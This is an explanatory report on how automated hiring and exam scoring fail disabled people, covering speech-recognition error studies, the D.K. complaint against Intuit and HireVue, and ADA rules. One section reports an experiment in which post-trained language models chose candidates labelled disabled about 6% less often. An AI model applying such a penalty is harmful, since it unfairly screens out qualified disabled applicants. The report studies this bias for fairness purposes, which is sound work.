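# How automated assessment systems should handle people outside their design assumptions

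## What an automated assessment assumes about the person it scores

Automated assessment is the use of software to score what people say, write or do in a test. Employers use it to screen job applicants through recorded video interviews and short computer games, and examination bodies use it to mark essays and spoken answers. HireVue, an American company that sells interview software, has hosted more than 40 million video interviews for over 1,100 customers, according to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025).

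A score from an automated assessment means what its designers intend only if their design assumptions hold for the person who took the test. For example, the person must have heard the question and must speak in a way the software can transcribe. When an assumption fails, the software often still returns a score that looks like any other. It is therefore important that the system, or the people running it, can tell when an assumption has failed for a particular person.

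### Constructs and validity

A *construct* is the skill or trait that a test is meant to measure, such as teamwork or knowledge of American history. *Validity* is how far evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. This definition closely follows the wording of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional reference in the United States. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish the *Standards* jointly.

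On this definition, a test cannot be called "valid" without qualification. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick, whose work shaped the modern view, argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and to the actions people base on them. Some theorists prefer to separate the meaning of a score from its use. Shepard (2016) argues for keeping them together because a test's designers already have a particular use in mind and the evidence has to address that use.

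*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* describes language models trained to score spoken answers in a job simulation. The models' scores correlated at .66 to .74 with human raters' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. They correlated at only .08 to .21, before statistical correction, with supervisors' ratings of job performance. This is good evidence for using the software in place of a human rater, but much weaker evidence for using its scores to predict job performance.

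Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which test developers call *construct-irrelevant variance*. Messick gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers score too low for what they know. Scores can be too high as well, as when a reading test uses a passage that some candidates already know well.

People can disagree about which of a system's demands are irrelevant, and they must settle what the score is for before they can judge which demands are unfair. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". Likewise, fluent speech may be part of the job for a telephone agent but irrelevant for a database administrator who answers the same interview question.

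The current edition of the *Standards* dates from 2014, and NCME's *Testing Standards* page still presents it. In June 2024 the three bodies named a committee to revise it, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April session on the revision, one of a series in which AERA and NCME presented proposed changes and asked members for comments. Respondents to an earlier survey had asked for guidance on AI and automation, as Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*. Until a new edition appears, anyone judging an AI scorer relies on principles written before large language models were used for scoring.

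### One answer on its way to a score

The designers of an automated video interview assume that the applicant can perceive the question, compose an answer within the time limit and give it in the required form, with working equipment and a tolerably quiet room. An applicant for a hotel job, for example, might be asked about a time when a guest was angry and have a short while to think before recording an answer. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-interview scorer, and in one of the datasets used to build it, hotel employees had 60 seconds to prepare and 60 seconds to respond. Designers make the same assumptions even in looser set-ups such as HireVue's, which lets candidates choose when to record and on which device, and allows several attempts.

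Next, software turns the speech into text. According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, its transcription service has an average word error rate in English below 10%, which is about as good as human transcribers manage. The word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, as a share of the words spoken. An average over many speakers doesn't guarantee accuracy for any one of them, so relying on it assumes that the applicant's speech resembles the speech used to calculate it. On a help page for customers, HireVue acknowledges that a speech impediment or an unfamiliar language can make transcription less accurate, and that in extreme cases the candidate may get an "Insufficient Data" error. In a less extreme case, a transcript with a fifth of its words wrong may lower the applicant's score without triggering an error.

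HireVue scores only the words of an answer. A language model turns the transcript into numbers, with a separate model for each of 19 competencies, and a statistical model converts the numbers into a score that imitates human ratings. Over 99,411 answers, these scores correlated at .69 with those of expert raters. Wang and colleagues also use the picture and measures of pauses, pitch, loudness and speaking rate, and their training rules tie the pace of speech to the rating for speaking skills. For an applicant who stammers, that rating may reflect the impairment rather than the skill.

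A third approach is to give a general-purpose language model the transcript and written instructions. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), which tests how such models treat hesitant wording, instructs them to give a mark from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth. The lowest mark means that the person fails to show the competency whatever guidance they get, which one short answer can hardly establish. Alsayed (2026) points out in *When AI Should Not Decide* that an incomplete answer may fail to demonstrate an ability without showing that the candidate lacks it. All of these designs assume that an applicant who has the ability will show it in the features the scorer uses.

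Finally, someone compares the score with a pass mark, which the employer normally sets. In a sample arrangement from HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022), recruiters advance candidates who score 67% or more, and watch the recordings of those who score between 33% and 67% before deciding. They reject candidates who score 33% or less or put them on hold, and watch their recordings only if there are too few other applicants. Candidates with too little data get a retake.

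The arrangement is sensible for the people its designers had in mind, but it works badly for an applicant whose speech the software garbles. If the garbling is severe, the retake uses the same transcription software. If it is moderate, the applicant scores in the low band, where perhaps nobody will listen to the recording. Using the pass mark assumes that a given score means the same thing for every applicant.

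Measurement theorists have a general account of this sequence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises Michael Kane's version, which treats validation as an argument made up of linked inferences: from a performance to a score, from that score to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. Each inference rests on assumptions that need their own evidence. Good agreement with human raters supports only the inference from performance to score.

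### Four kinds of assumption

It helps to sort a system's assumptions by what has to be true of the person, since the remedies differ.

| Kind | What must be true | Someone for whom it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The person can perceive the task and respond in a form that the system can capture | A deaf candidate who gets a spoken question without captions |
| Inference | The behaviour that the system measures indicates the construct | A candidate who stammers, if the system counts pauses |
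| Comparison | People like this one were in the training data or the norm group (the earlier test-takers who give a score its meaning) | A candidate with a rare speech condition or an uncommon accent |
| Conditions | The time, place and equipment suit the person | A candidate whose pain or fatigue makes a long sitting impossible |

Test developers are most familiar with assumptions about access. Lovett's (2023) training module for NCME, *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates the target skills a test is designed to measure from the access skills a person needs to take it. In a statistics exam, the access skills include seeing the questions, sustaining attention and filling in small circles with a pencil. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) attributes access problems to test features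 that interact with a person's characteristics in unintended ways. The deaf candidate in the table, for example, has no difficulty with the question when captions are provided.

Inference assumptions are harder to see because they sit inside the scoring model. Vendors sometimes abandon them. HireVue stopped scoring facial expressions in March 2020, after internal research on how much predictive power language analysis had gained, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021). Researchers still study such cues. In *Beyond traditional interviews*, Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) extracted words, facial expressions and voice characteristics from 710 mock interviews to predict personality.

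A system that scores only words may also measure something other than the intended skills. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored 117 people's written answers for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and the four scores were substantially correlated. People good at one of these skills may tend to be good at the others, or the model may have been scoring something common to all the answers, such as polished writing. In the second case, anyone who thinks well but writes awkwardly would lose marks on all four.

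The description of the training sample is the place to look for comparison assumptions. The hotel dataset of Wang and colleagues covered 101 employees of three hotels in southern China, about ten of them in the test group, and the researchers do not claim that the results hold for other hotels or populations. Commercial samples are larger. HireVue describes several thousand rated answers per question, from several regions of the world. Its guide breaks down a recent sample by gender, race, age, geography and industry, but not by disability, so a buyer cannot tell from the breakdown whether the sample included anyone with impaired speech. The guide also describes a training method that penalises score gaps between demographic groups, but such a method can act only on groups that the data identify.

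Any candidate, disabled or not, may lack the conditions an assessment assumes. HireVue says that letting candidates choose when to record improves equality of opportunity, and for parents and shift workers it probably does. But candidates also have to find a quiet room, a working microphone and a stable connection themselves. People with fluctuating illnesses may be able to manage a test on Monday but not on Thursday.

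One person can fall outside several assumptions at once. If someone has cerebral palsy, the software may transcribe their speech poorly, the scorer may mark them down for pauses, the training data may include no one with their condition, and the time limit may be too short for them to finish. Better transcription would fix only part of this.

### Who falls outside, and why disability is different

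Disabled people are the largest concern here, but others are affected too. Speakers with uncommon accents and people working in a second language depend on the same transcription software. Even when the transcript is accurate, a speaker's style can affect the score. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes work by Rao and colleagues in which language models scored Indian and British interview transcripts differently, which they attributed to linguistic features. Unusual careers cause problems earlier, when software searches or ranks CVs. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that a rare job title can prevent software from finding a qualified person, and that systems should treat missing information as unknown instead of counting it against the candidate.

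Disability differs from most categories that fairness checks use, partly because it is so varied. Rodriguez and Thurlow put disabled people at about 13.6% of the US population, but that figure includes blind people, people with chronic pain, people with dyslexia and many others whose difficulties with a given test have little in common. A system might treat the group fairly on average while failing nearly everyone in it who has a speech impairment. Even knowing a person's diagnosis may not help much in predicting which part of a test will cause them trouble.

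Many disabled people also do not disclose their disability. A job applicant who needs a change to an interview must weigh that need against the risk that the employer will think less of them, and Zhao and Wei identify such tensions over disclosure as a theme of recent research on AI in hiring. The company that runs the scorer therefore often has no record of who was disabled. Records of who received help are a poor substitute. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of disabled pupils with test accommodations ranged from 0.7% to 89.9% across American states, grades and subjects. This spread probably reflects how schools assign help more than what pupils need.

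The remedy also differs. HireVue stresses that all candidates face the same questions and the same scoring algorithm. That consistency is a useful safeguard against prejudiced interviewers, but it doesn't help a deaf candidate given an audio-only question. That candidate needs different treatment, which disability law often requires. Designing for a wide range of people from the start reduces this need, but Lovett expects individual decisions to remain common.

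An *accommodation* ("reasonable adjustment" in UK law) changes how a person takes or answers a test but not the construct it measures, as when a deaf candidate reads the questions in a test of problem-solving. A *modification* changes the construct, so the resulting scores are no longer comparable with other people's, as when a test of typing speed drops its time limit. Lovett cautions that it is often unclear whether a particular change has kept the scores comparable.

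## How automated scoring goes wrong for disabled people

Researchers have measured some of these failures much better than others. They have solid figures on how badly software transcribes impaired speech, a little evidence on how transcription errors change test scores, and one very large experiment on language models that choose between job applicants. The studies used research recordings, language and admissions tests, and invented CVs, not records from a working hiring system.

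### Speech that the software gets wrong

Transcription is now good for most speakers. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best system has a word error rate of about 2% for people reading aloud and 5–12% for spontaneous speech, compared with 20–30% for the best systems of 2005. Interview answers are spontaneous, so 5–12% is the fairer comparison for the figures below.

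Speech recognisers make far more errors than average for some speakers with no known disability. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026) reports how a recogniser called CrisperWhisper performed on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. The average error rate was 9.88%, close to the figure HireVue gives for its own service. Nine speakers had rates between 6% and 8.5%, but one had a rate of 32.39%, or almost 400 errors in about five minutes.

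*Dysarthria* is a group of speech disorders in which damage to the nervous system weakens control of the muscles used for speaking. Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can all cause it. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services over two days in September 2025. It used 732 recorded utterances from eight speakers, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS, and grouped the results by the severity labels supplied with the recordings.

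| Severity | Speakers | Utterances | Error rate, best service | Error rate, worst service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

For the two mildly affected speakers, most services did about as well as they do for people without dysarthria. For moderate dysarthria, even the best service would make about 27 errors in a 150-word answer. Those errors may leave much of the meaning intact. On one measure of preserved meaning, the leading services scored above 80 out of 100 for moderate dysarthria, but every service scored below 60 for severe dysarthria.

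Two speakers can't represent everyone with mild or moderate dysarthria. Error rates also varied widely among people with the same severity label, averaging 49.3% across the services for one severely affected speaker and 77.5% for another. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones, which probably gave cleaner sound than most applicants get at home. The services have changed since September 2025, and Alsayegh and Masood advise checking current performance before choosing one.

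The eight services produced about 2,270 transcripts of severely dysarthric speech, and only 14 were empty. The rest contained text, however wrong, so a check for missing speech would have caught almost none of the failures.

Four of the services were general-purpose language models that accept audio. For severe dysarthria they did no better than conventional recognisers, although such models might be expected to work out unclear words from context. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages. Instructing it to transcribe the English verbatim cut its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, but similar instructions made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worse on some milder speech. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), however, reports that recognisers that decode speech through a language model kept lower error rates than other designs as severity rose.

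Assessment software that uses context to fill in unclear passages with likely words may score a likely answer instead of the candidate's, even when this method lowers the error rate.

For people who stammer, the correct transcript depends on its purpose. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 3,430 samples of interviews with people who stammer. It compared each output with a verbatim transcript, which keeps every repetition, and with an "intended" transcript, which leaves out repetitions and fillers. NVIDIA's Canary model had the lowest error rate on the intended version, at 13.85%, but its rate on the verbatim version was 21.95%. A different NVIDIA model was best on the verbatim version, at 17.20%, but its rate on the intended version was 27.43%. The weakest model was above 65% on both. The study did not test fluent speakers on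 the same material, so the gap between these figures and the usual 5–12% is only a rough guide to how much stammering increases errors.

An employer who wants to score what a candidate meant to say should ask for error rates measured against a transcript of the intended words. A verbatim transcript includes every repeated syllable, and the scorer may treat the repetitions as poor expression. But a model that tidies speech can also change its meaning. Canary turned "you're a bully", spoken with repetitions, into "you're bullied", which would matter in an answer about a conflict at work. Somebody also has to read a sample of the transcripts, because the error rate doesn't distinguish such a mistake from a harmless difference like "20 percent" where the reference transcript has "twenty percent".

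Research on stammering may not answer a buyer's questions. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues reviewed the field and surveyed 70 people, including adults who stammer and speech-language pathologists, for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026). They found that research priorities often don't match what these people need.

Speech recognition accuracy varies widely among deaf speakers. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), deaf participants spoke to Amazon's Alexa in their natural voices. Half had no recognition errors. Two had an error rate of 100% and often could not wake the device, and the others had error rates from 0.61% to 30.91%. Requests to a voice assistant are short and predictable, so interview answers would probably be harder to recognize.

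Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, tested commercial recognisers on 850 audio files of deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing speakers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites the study in its *Complaint of Discrimination* against HireVue and one of its customers, and says the software got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. That is a litigant's summary, though one would expect recognition to be worse for these speakers. According to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), commercial models recognise deaf speech poorly partly because most of them learn from fluent, non-disabled speakers.

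Given the spread in the Alexa study, a short trial recording, checked by a person, would tell an employer more than any published average.

### What the errors do to a score

A bad transcript does not always lower the score, according to an early study by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English. *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments* (Loukina and Buzick, 2017) compared human scores with those of SpeechRater, ETS's scoring software, on six spontaneous speaking tasks per person. The study included test takers with documented speech or hearing impairments who had received accommodations, as well as people whose answers human raters had passed to a scoring leader because they heard signs of a speech impairment.

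For both groups, SpeechRater's scores tended to be higher than the human ones. The word error rate in a smaller subsample was also higher than in a control group, which suggests that faulty transcription contributed to the discrepancy. The study was small and exploratory, and it tested non-native speakers with software that is now old. It also doesn't establish which scores were right, since the software may have missed real weaknesses in the person's English or the raters may have marked down impaired speech. Still, the results suggest that looking for errors only among low scores could miss some. The raters had at least noticed something unusual in some of the answers and sent them to a colleague.

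The newer studies of dysarthria and stammering measure only transcription errors, so they don't show how much a given error rate lowers a candidate's score. The effect depends on which words are lost. Leaving out "um" makes no difference, but leaving out the one sentence in which a candidate explains how they calmed an angry guest might lower the score a lot. A vendor could measure the effect of transcription fairly cheaply by scoring the same answers from the software's transcript and from a careful human one, then taking the difference.

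Written tests don't involve transcription, but spelling and length can still affect the score. In 2016 Heather Buzick and colleagues compared human and machine scores on graduate admissions essays by people with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On average, the software and the human raters gave similar scores in every group, although the groups differed in essay length and spelling errors.

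This is only partly reassuring about the scoring software of the time. If human raters mark a thoughtful essay down for its spelling, software that agrees with them will too. The result also does not carry over to language models, which score essays differently. A vendor that sells a language-model marker should repeat the comparison with disabled writers before claiming that its scores are fair to them.

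### When a model is told that an applicant is disabled

Software can also treat applicants worse because it correctly identifies them as disabled. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 language models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment.

For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates with realistic levels of education, experience and skill. They then made eight versions of each CV, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. A standard block of text near the top of each CV gave these details, with disability recorded only as "reports a disability" and no condition named. The researchers drew 400 pairs of CVs per occupation and asked each model to pick one candidate from every pair, for a total of 70,800 choices per model.

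The two candidates in a pair always came from different profiles, so they differed in qualifications as well as in the stated facts. Wang, Shen and Thaler separated these influences with a regression, which in simplified form is:

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = β₁ × (difference in disability) + β₂ × (difference in gender) + β₃ × (difference in race) + effects of qualifications and order

The difference in disability is 1 if only candidate A is disabled, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the effect of the disability label with everything else held equal. The comparison between "otherwise identical" candidates in the findings comes from the statistics, since no model ever chose between two CVs that differed only in the label.

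Across the 20 models that had been through *post-training*, the stage in which developers adapt a model to follow instructions and human preferences, disabled candidates were selected about 6% less often than otherwise identical ones (β₁ = −0.066). If two equally qualified people competed, the disabled one would win about 48 times in 100. The penalty was about the same as for having half a year less education. The same models favoured women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%.

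The 6% is an average across models. Some favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them by much more than 6%, so an employer needs the figure for the model it uses. Most of the models are from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

Human employers appear to discriminate much more than the models do. Wang, Shen and Thaler's main benchmark is a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. An American experiment they also cite found a gap of 26%. These figures are only roughly comparable with the models' 6%, because a real employer can invite both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose exactly one. Still, the gap is large enough that some employers would plausibly discriminate less against openly disabled applicants if a model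 did the initial screening. But many employers may use the same few models, and an applicant would then face the same penalty everywhere.

To find the source of the penalty, the researchers compared ten *matched pairs* of models. Each pair consists of the same model before post-training, when it had learned only to predict ordinary text, and after. Since both versions share an architecture and initial training, a difference in their choices is evidence that post-training caused it.

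Post-training worsened the disability penalty by 152%, but from a small starting point. In these pairs, the models went from choosing disabled candidates about 3% less often to about 8% less often. Everything else on the CV had almost no effect on the models' choices before post-training and a far larger effect afterward. Measured against the weight given to education, the disability penalty shrank from the equivalent of about 1.6 years to 0.9. But their chance of selection matters most to disabled applicants, and post-training lowered that chance while raising it for women and Black candidates.

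The penalty grew when a CV showed no work experience, from about 7% to about 11% among post-trained models. Without a work history to assess, the models may have relied more on an association between disability and lower ability. The larger penalty would hurt applicants whose disability has kept them from getting a first job.

Wang, Shen and Thaler also looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo-3, from the research institute AI2, the only model family in their sample with fully open data. They used a language model to classify 110,295 examples from the safety portion of that data, about 5% of the post-training set they drew on. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, not far below race at 5.1% and gender at 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples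 that argue for a group's equality, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

Measurements inside the larger Olmo-3 model fit this account. The researchers changed a candidate's label from non-disabled to disabled and recorded how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. By the final layer, post-training had made the disability label count more against the candidate, and the labels for women and Black candidates count more in their favour.

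The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not test it directly by retraining a model on more balanced data. Their other suggestion may matter as much, because norms about race and gender mostly require a decision-maker to ignore the characteristic, whereas treating a disabled person fairly often requires taking the disability into account.

### The complaint of D.K.

The best-known case about a disabled applicant and a recorded video interview is that of D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit, the American company that makes the tax software TurboTax. In March 2025 the ACLU and three partners, including Public Justice, filed a complaint on her behalf against Intuit and HireVue with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Public Justice, 2025). The account below is the complainants', and both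 companies reject it.

D.K. speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. According to the ACLU's complaint, she had worked at Intuit since late 2019, earned a bonus every year and risen to a role supporting about 400 tax associates. Early on, she received an oddly low performance score from software that measured how closely she followed a script on customer calls. She and her manager concluded that the software was transcribing her speech incorrectly. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat but did not change the software. If the complaint is right, Intuit had learned years before the interview that automated transcription could fail for her, and only because a manager met with her and asked why one score didn't match the others.

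In 2024, D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit invited her to a HireVue video interview. The invitation included an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. She asked for live captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles she could switch on, but there was no such option when she began the interview. She relied instead on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The assessment took her about three hours.

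Intuit rejected D.K. in August. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening". In an account on the ACLU of Florida's website, she called that comment "deeply offensive".

The complaint alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed D.K.'s speech badly and lowered her score as a result. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The parties therefore dispute whether any software scored D.K.'s answers. She bases her belief that the feedback came from an automated analysis on the email's return address and generic wording.

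If HireVue is right, the claim about misread speech mostly doesn't apply to this interview. The claim about captions still applies, because she would have needed captions to follow the questions even if a person had watched the whole recording.

The filing is a charge before two agencies, not a lawsuit like *Mobley v. Workday*, in which applicants are suing another maker of hiring software. Her lawyers' case page, Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists no outcome. As of early December 2026, neither the agencies nor the parties appear to have announced a ruling or settlement.

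The ACLU (2026) has since brought a complaint in California about a different kind of test, Criteria Corporation's Emotify, which asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. Even if the software recorded every answer correctly, the test could still penalise people for lacking an ability that the job doesn't require.

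### Three errors that need different remedies

An employer that doubts a disabled applicant's score should first work out which of three things went wrong, because a remedy for one does little to fix the others.

Sometimes *the person cannot access the task*, as in D.K.'s account of the missing subtitles. The system then scores an answer to a question the candidate only partly understood, and no improvement in the scoring model can recover the answer they would have given. The remedy is to change how the employer delivers the test, for example by providing captions, a screen reader, more time or another way to respond. Evidence of the problem is usually easy to get, because the candidate knows they missed the question and can say so if asked.

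In other cases the candidate understands the question and answers it well, but *the system misreads the answer* because the software garbles the speech or counts a stammer against them. Captions for the questions don't help here. The employer needs a better transcript, a scorer that ignores fluency where the job doesn't require it, or a person who listens to the recording. This error is harder to spot because candidates rarely see the transcript, but keeping the recording makes it possible to check.

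Finally, *a stated disability can lower the judgement* even when the system has processed everything correctly, as in the experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler. A single case will almost never reveal a 6% penalty, because applicants differ in so many other ways, so finding it takes many paired CVs. The obvious remedy is to keep information about disability away from the scoring model. But a candidate who asks for captions has to disclose some of that information, so the request should go to a person or system that arranges the interview and plays no part in the scoring. If the employer instead removes every mention of disability from the whole process, it may remove the bias but leave a deaf candidate without captions.

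## What disability law requires of a test

Disability law requires several of these remedies. The details vary by country, but assessors in most places must answer similar questions: whether the test rejects disabled people who could do the job, whether its scores reflect the skill or the impairment, whether candidates can get the changes they need, and whether the test improperly collects information about their health.

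In the United States, the main law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. Its employment rules apply to employers with 15 or more employees, and the central ones are in 42 U.S.C. § 12112, *Discrimination*. The fullest official explanation of how they apply to software is the EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), which the agency has since removed from its website. The removal did not change employers' duties, because the document explained existing duties and had no legal force of its own.

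### Does the test reject disabled people who could do the job?

Section 12112(b)(6) prohibits tests and other selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled person or a class of disabled people. The employer has a defence if it shows that the criterion, as used, is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Under section 12113(a), the defence fails if a reasonable accommodation would have let the person meet the standard.

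The EEOC gives the example of an employer that requires a score of 90% on a video game that tests memory. A blind applicant cannot play the game and so fails, though they may have an excellent memory and be able to do the job. The vendor may have sound studies showing that the game measures memory in most people, but those studies do not show that it does so for someone who cannot see the screen.

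A test can also screen someone out unlawfully even when it measures them correctly. Suppose an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder scores poorly on ignoring distractions and would struggle in the employer's open-plan office. The ADA may entitle that applicant to a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones, and with those they might do the job well. Software that learns from current successful employees predicts performance under the usual working conditions, but this applicant may work under different ones.

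One rejected person is enough for a claim under this provision, so an employer can't defeat the claim by showing that disabled applicants do well on average. The EEOC warned buyers that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" have usually compared results by race or sex, which does not rule out harm to an individual with a particular disability. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers should validate tests that affect racial groups or the sexes unequally, do not apply to disability.

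The EEOC's main advice was to measure necessary abilities directly. If a job requires writing reports, for example, the employer should test how well applicants write reports, not use software that compares their personalities with those of good report writers.

### Does the score reflect the skill or the impairment?

Section 12112(b)(7) comes closest to a legal rule against construct-irrelevant variance. When an applicant has a disability that impairs sensory, manual or speaking skills, the employer must choose and give tests "in the most effective manner to ensure" that the results reflect what the tests purport to measure and not the impairment. The exception is a test of the impaired skill itself, such as a test of clear speech for a radio announcer.

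An employer has to identify what its test measures before it can tell whether the test complies. The EEOC thought software that judges problem-solving from speech patterns was unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly. An employer could reply that it is also testing spoken communication, but it would then have to show under section 12112(b)(6) that the job requires that skill.

The wording doesn't obviously help someone whose autism or depression lowers a personality score, because the impairment is not sensory, manual or related to speech. Such a person has to rely on the screen-out rule or ask for an accommodation. How much "most effective" requires of automated scoring is unsettled. On a plain reading, an employer that knows its software garbles a candidate's speech, and could easily have a person listen to the recording, would have trouble defending the software's score.

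The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* applies the same rule to computer games and online personality tests. It also advises employers to examine hiring technology before they use it and regularly afterwards.

### Can candidates get the changes they need?

Under section 12112(b)(5), an employer must make reasonable accommodations for the "known" limitations of a qualified applicant unless it can show undue hardship, which means significant difficulty or expense. It also must not reject an applicant because they would need an accommodation.

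The word "known" means that the duty usually starts with a request, but the request can be informal. An applicant makes one by telling the employer that a medical condition may make the test difficult or lower the result. They don't have to mention the ADA or use the word "accommodation". If the disability or the need is not obvious, the employer may ask for supporting medical documents, which it must keep confidential and store apart from the personnel file.

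When the documents show that a disability might make the test harder or the result less accurate, the employer must provide another format or a more accurate assessment, unless that would cause undue hardship. The EEOC describes a person with limited use of their hands taking a timed knowledge test on a keyboard. The employer should let them answer aloud or, if it cannot make the test accessible, consider a different test of the same knowledge. The employer never has to lower its performance standards or remove an essential part of the job.

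If an applicant reports a problem to the vendor that runs the test and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably liable even if it never heard about the problem. The EEOC suggested that employers either have vendors forward every request promptly or require them by contract to provide accommodations. According to D.K., her request for captions got a reply but not a working accommodation.

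Applicants can ask for an accommodation only if they know what might go wrong, so the EEOC recommended telling everyone in advance which traits the software measures, how it measures them and which disabilities might lower the result. It also advised training staff to recognise requests for a retest from people who have already received a poor score. Candidates often have no reason to suspect a problem with automated scoring until they see the result.

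### Does the test ask about health too early?

Section 12112(d) prohibits an employer, before making a job offer, from conducting a medical examination or asking whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is. The employer may ask about the applicant's ability to perform the job. After an offer, the employer may require a medical examination if every new employee in that line of work must take one and the results are kept in separate, confidential files.

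An employer can break this rule by using software whose questions don't sound medical. The EEOC took the view that a tool would be unlawful before an offer if it could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions, even if the applicant had no disability. A personality question, such as whether friends call the applicant "generally optimistic", is not a medical inquiry. But if someone with major depression answers no and is rejected as a result, the employer may have broken the screen-out rule.

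The ACLU relies on both rules in its complaint about Emotify, filed with California's Civil Rights Department on 6 October 2026. It argues that the test is so similar to diagnostic tests for autism that it is likely to reveal a disability, and so probably counts as a medical or psychological examination under the ADA and California law. If so, giving the test before a job offer would be unlawful even if autistic applicants scored as well as anyone else. The ACLU asks the department to investigate the test's maker, Criteria, and also raises concerns about the company's cognitive and personality tests, video interviews and proctoring software.

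The older case *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) helps the ACLU somewhat. A federal appeals court held that a psychological test designed partly to diagnose mental illness was a medical examination, although the employer said it used the test only to assess personality traits. Criteria is in a better position if Emotify merely resembles diagnostic tests. Criteria could argue that some jobs require recognising emotions, but an employer would then have to show that its own job is one of them.

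The ban on medical inquiries also affects how a system can check its own assumptions. Software that labels a candidate's speech as dysarthric comes close to diagnosing them. A warning of low confidence in a transcript describes only the transcript, so it would be safer for the employer to act on that warning, offering everyone who triggers it the same alternative way to answer without asking why the recording was hard to transcribe. The EEOC confirmed that an employer may describe the process to all applicants and ask whether they will need an accommodation to complete it.

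### Licensing and admission exams

The ADA has a separate rule for private bodies that offer exams for admission to schools and universities, or for professional and trade licences. Under the Justice Department's regulation, 28 CFR 36.309, they must choose and administer an exam so as to "best ensure" that the results reflect a disabled person's aptitude or achievement rather than impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills. As with employment tests, the exam may measure those skills if that is its purpose.

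The leading case is *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners* (2011). Stephanie Enyart, a law graduate who was legally blind, needed to take two exams for admission to the California bar. She asked to take them on a computer with software that enlarged the text and read it aloud at the same time. The Conference, which produces the exams, refused and offered alternatives such as a human reader, an audio recording, large print and a closed-circuit magnifier. Enyart produced evidence that she could not follow the questions well enough by listening alone and that the magnifier caused eye strain and nausea.

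The Conference argued that it had to offer only reasonable accommodations. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed and upheld orders that let Enyart use the software. It held that "best ensure" is a more demanding standard, so the question was whether the exam would measure her legal knowledge and not her eyesight. It was not enough for the Conference to show that its options had worked for other blind candidates, or that Enyart had managed with some of them in earlier exams. The court also observed that accommodations should improve as technology does.

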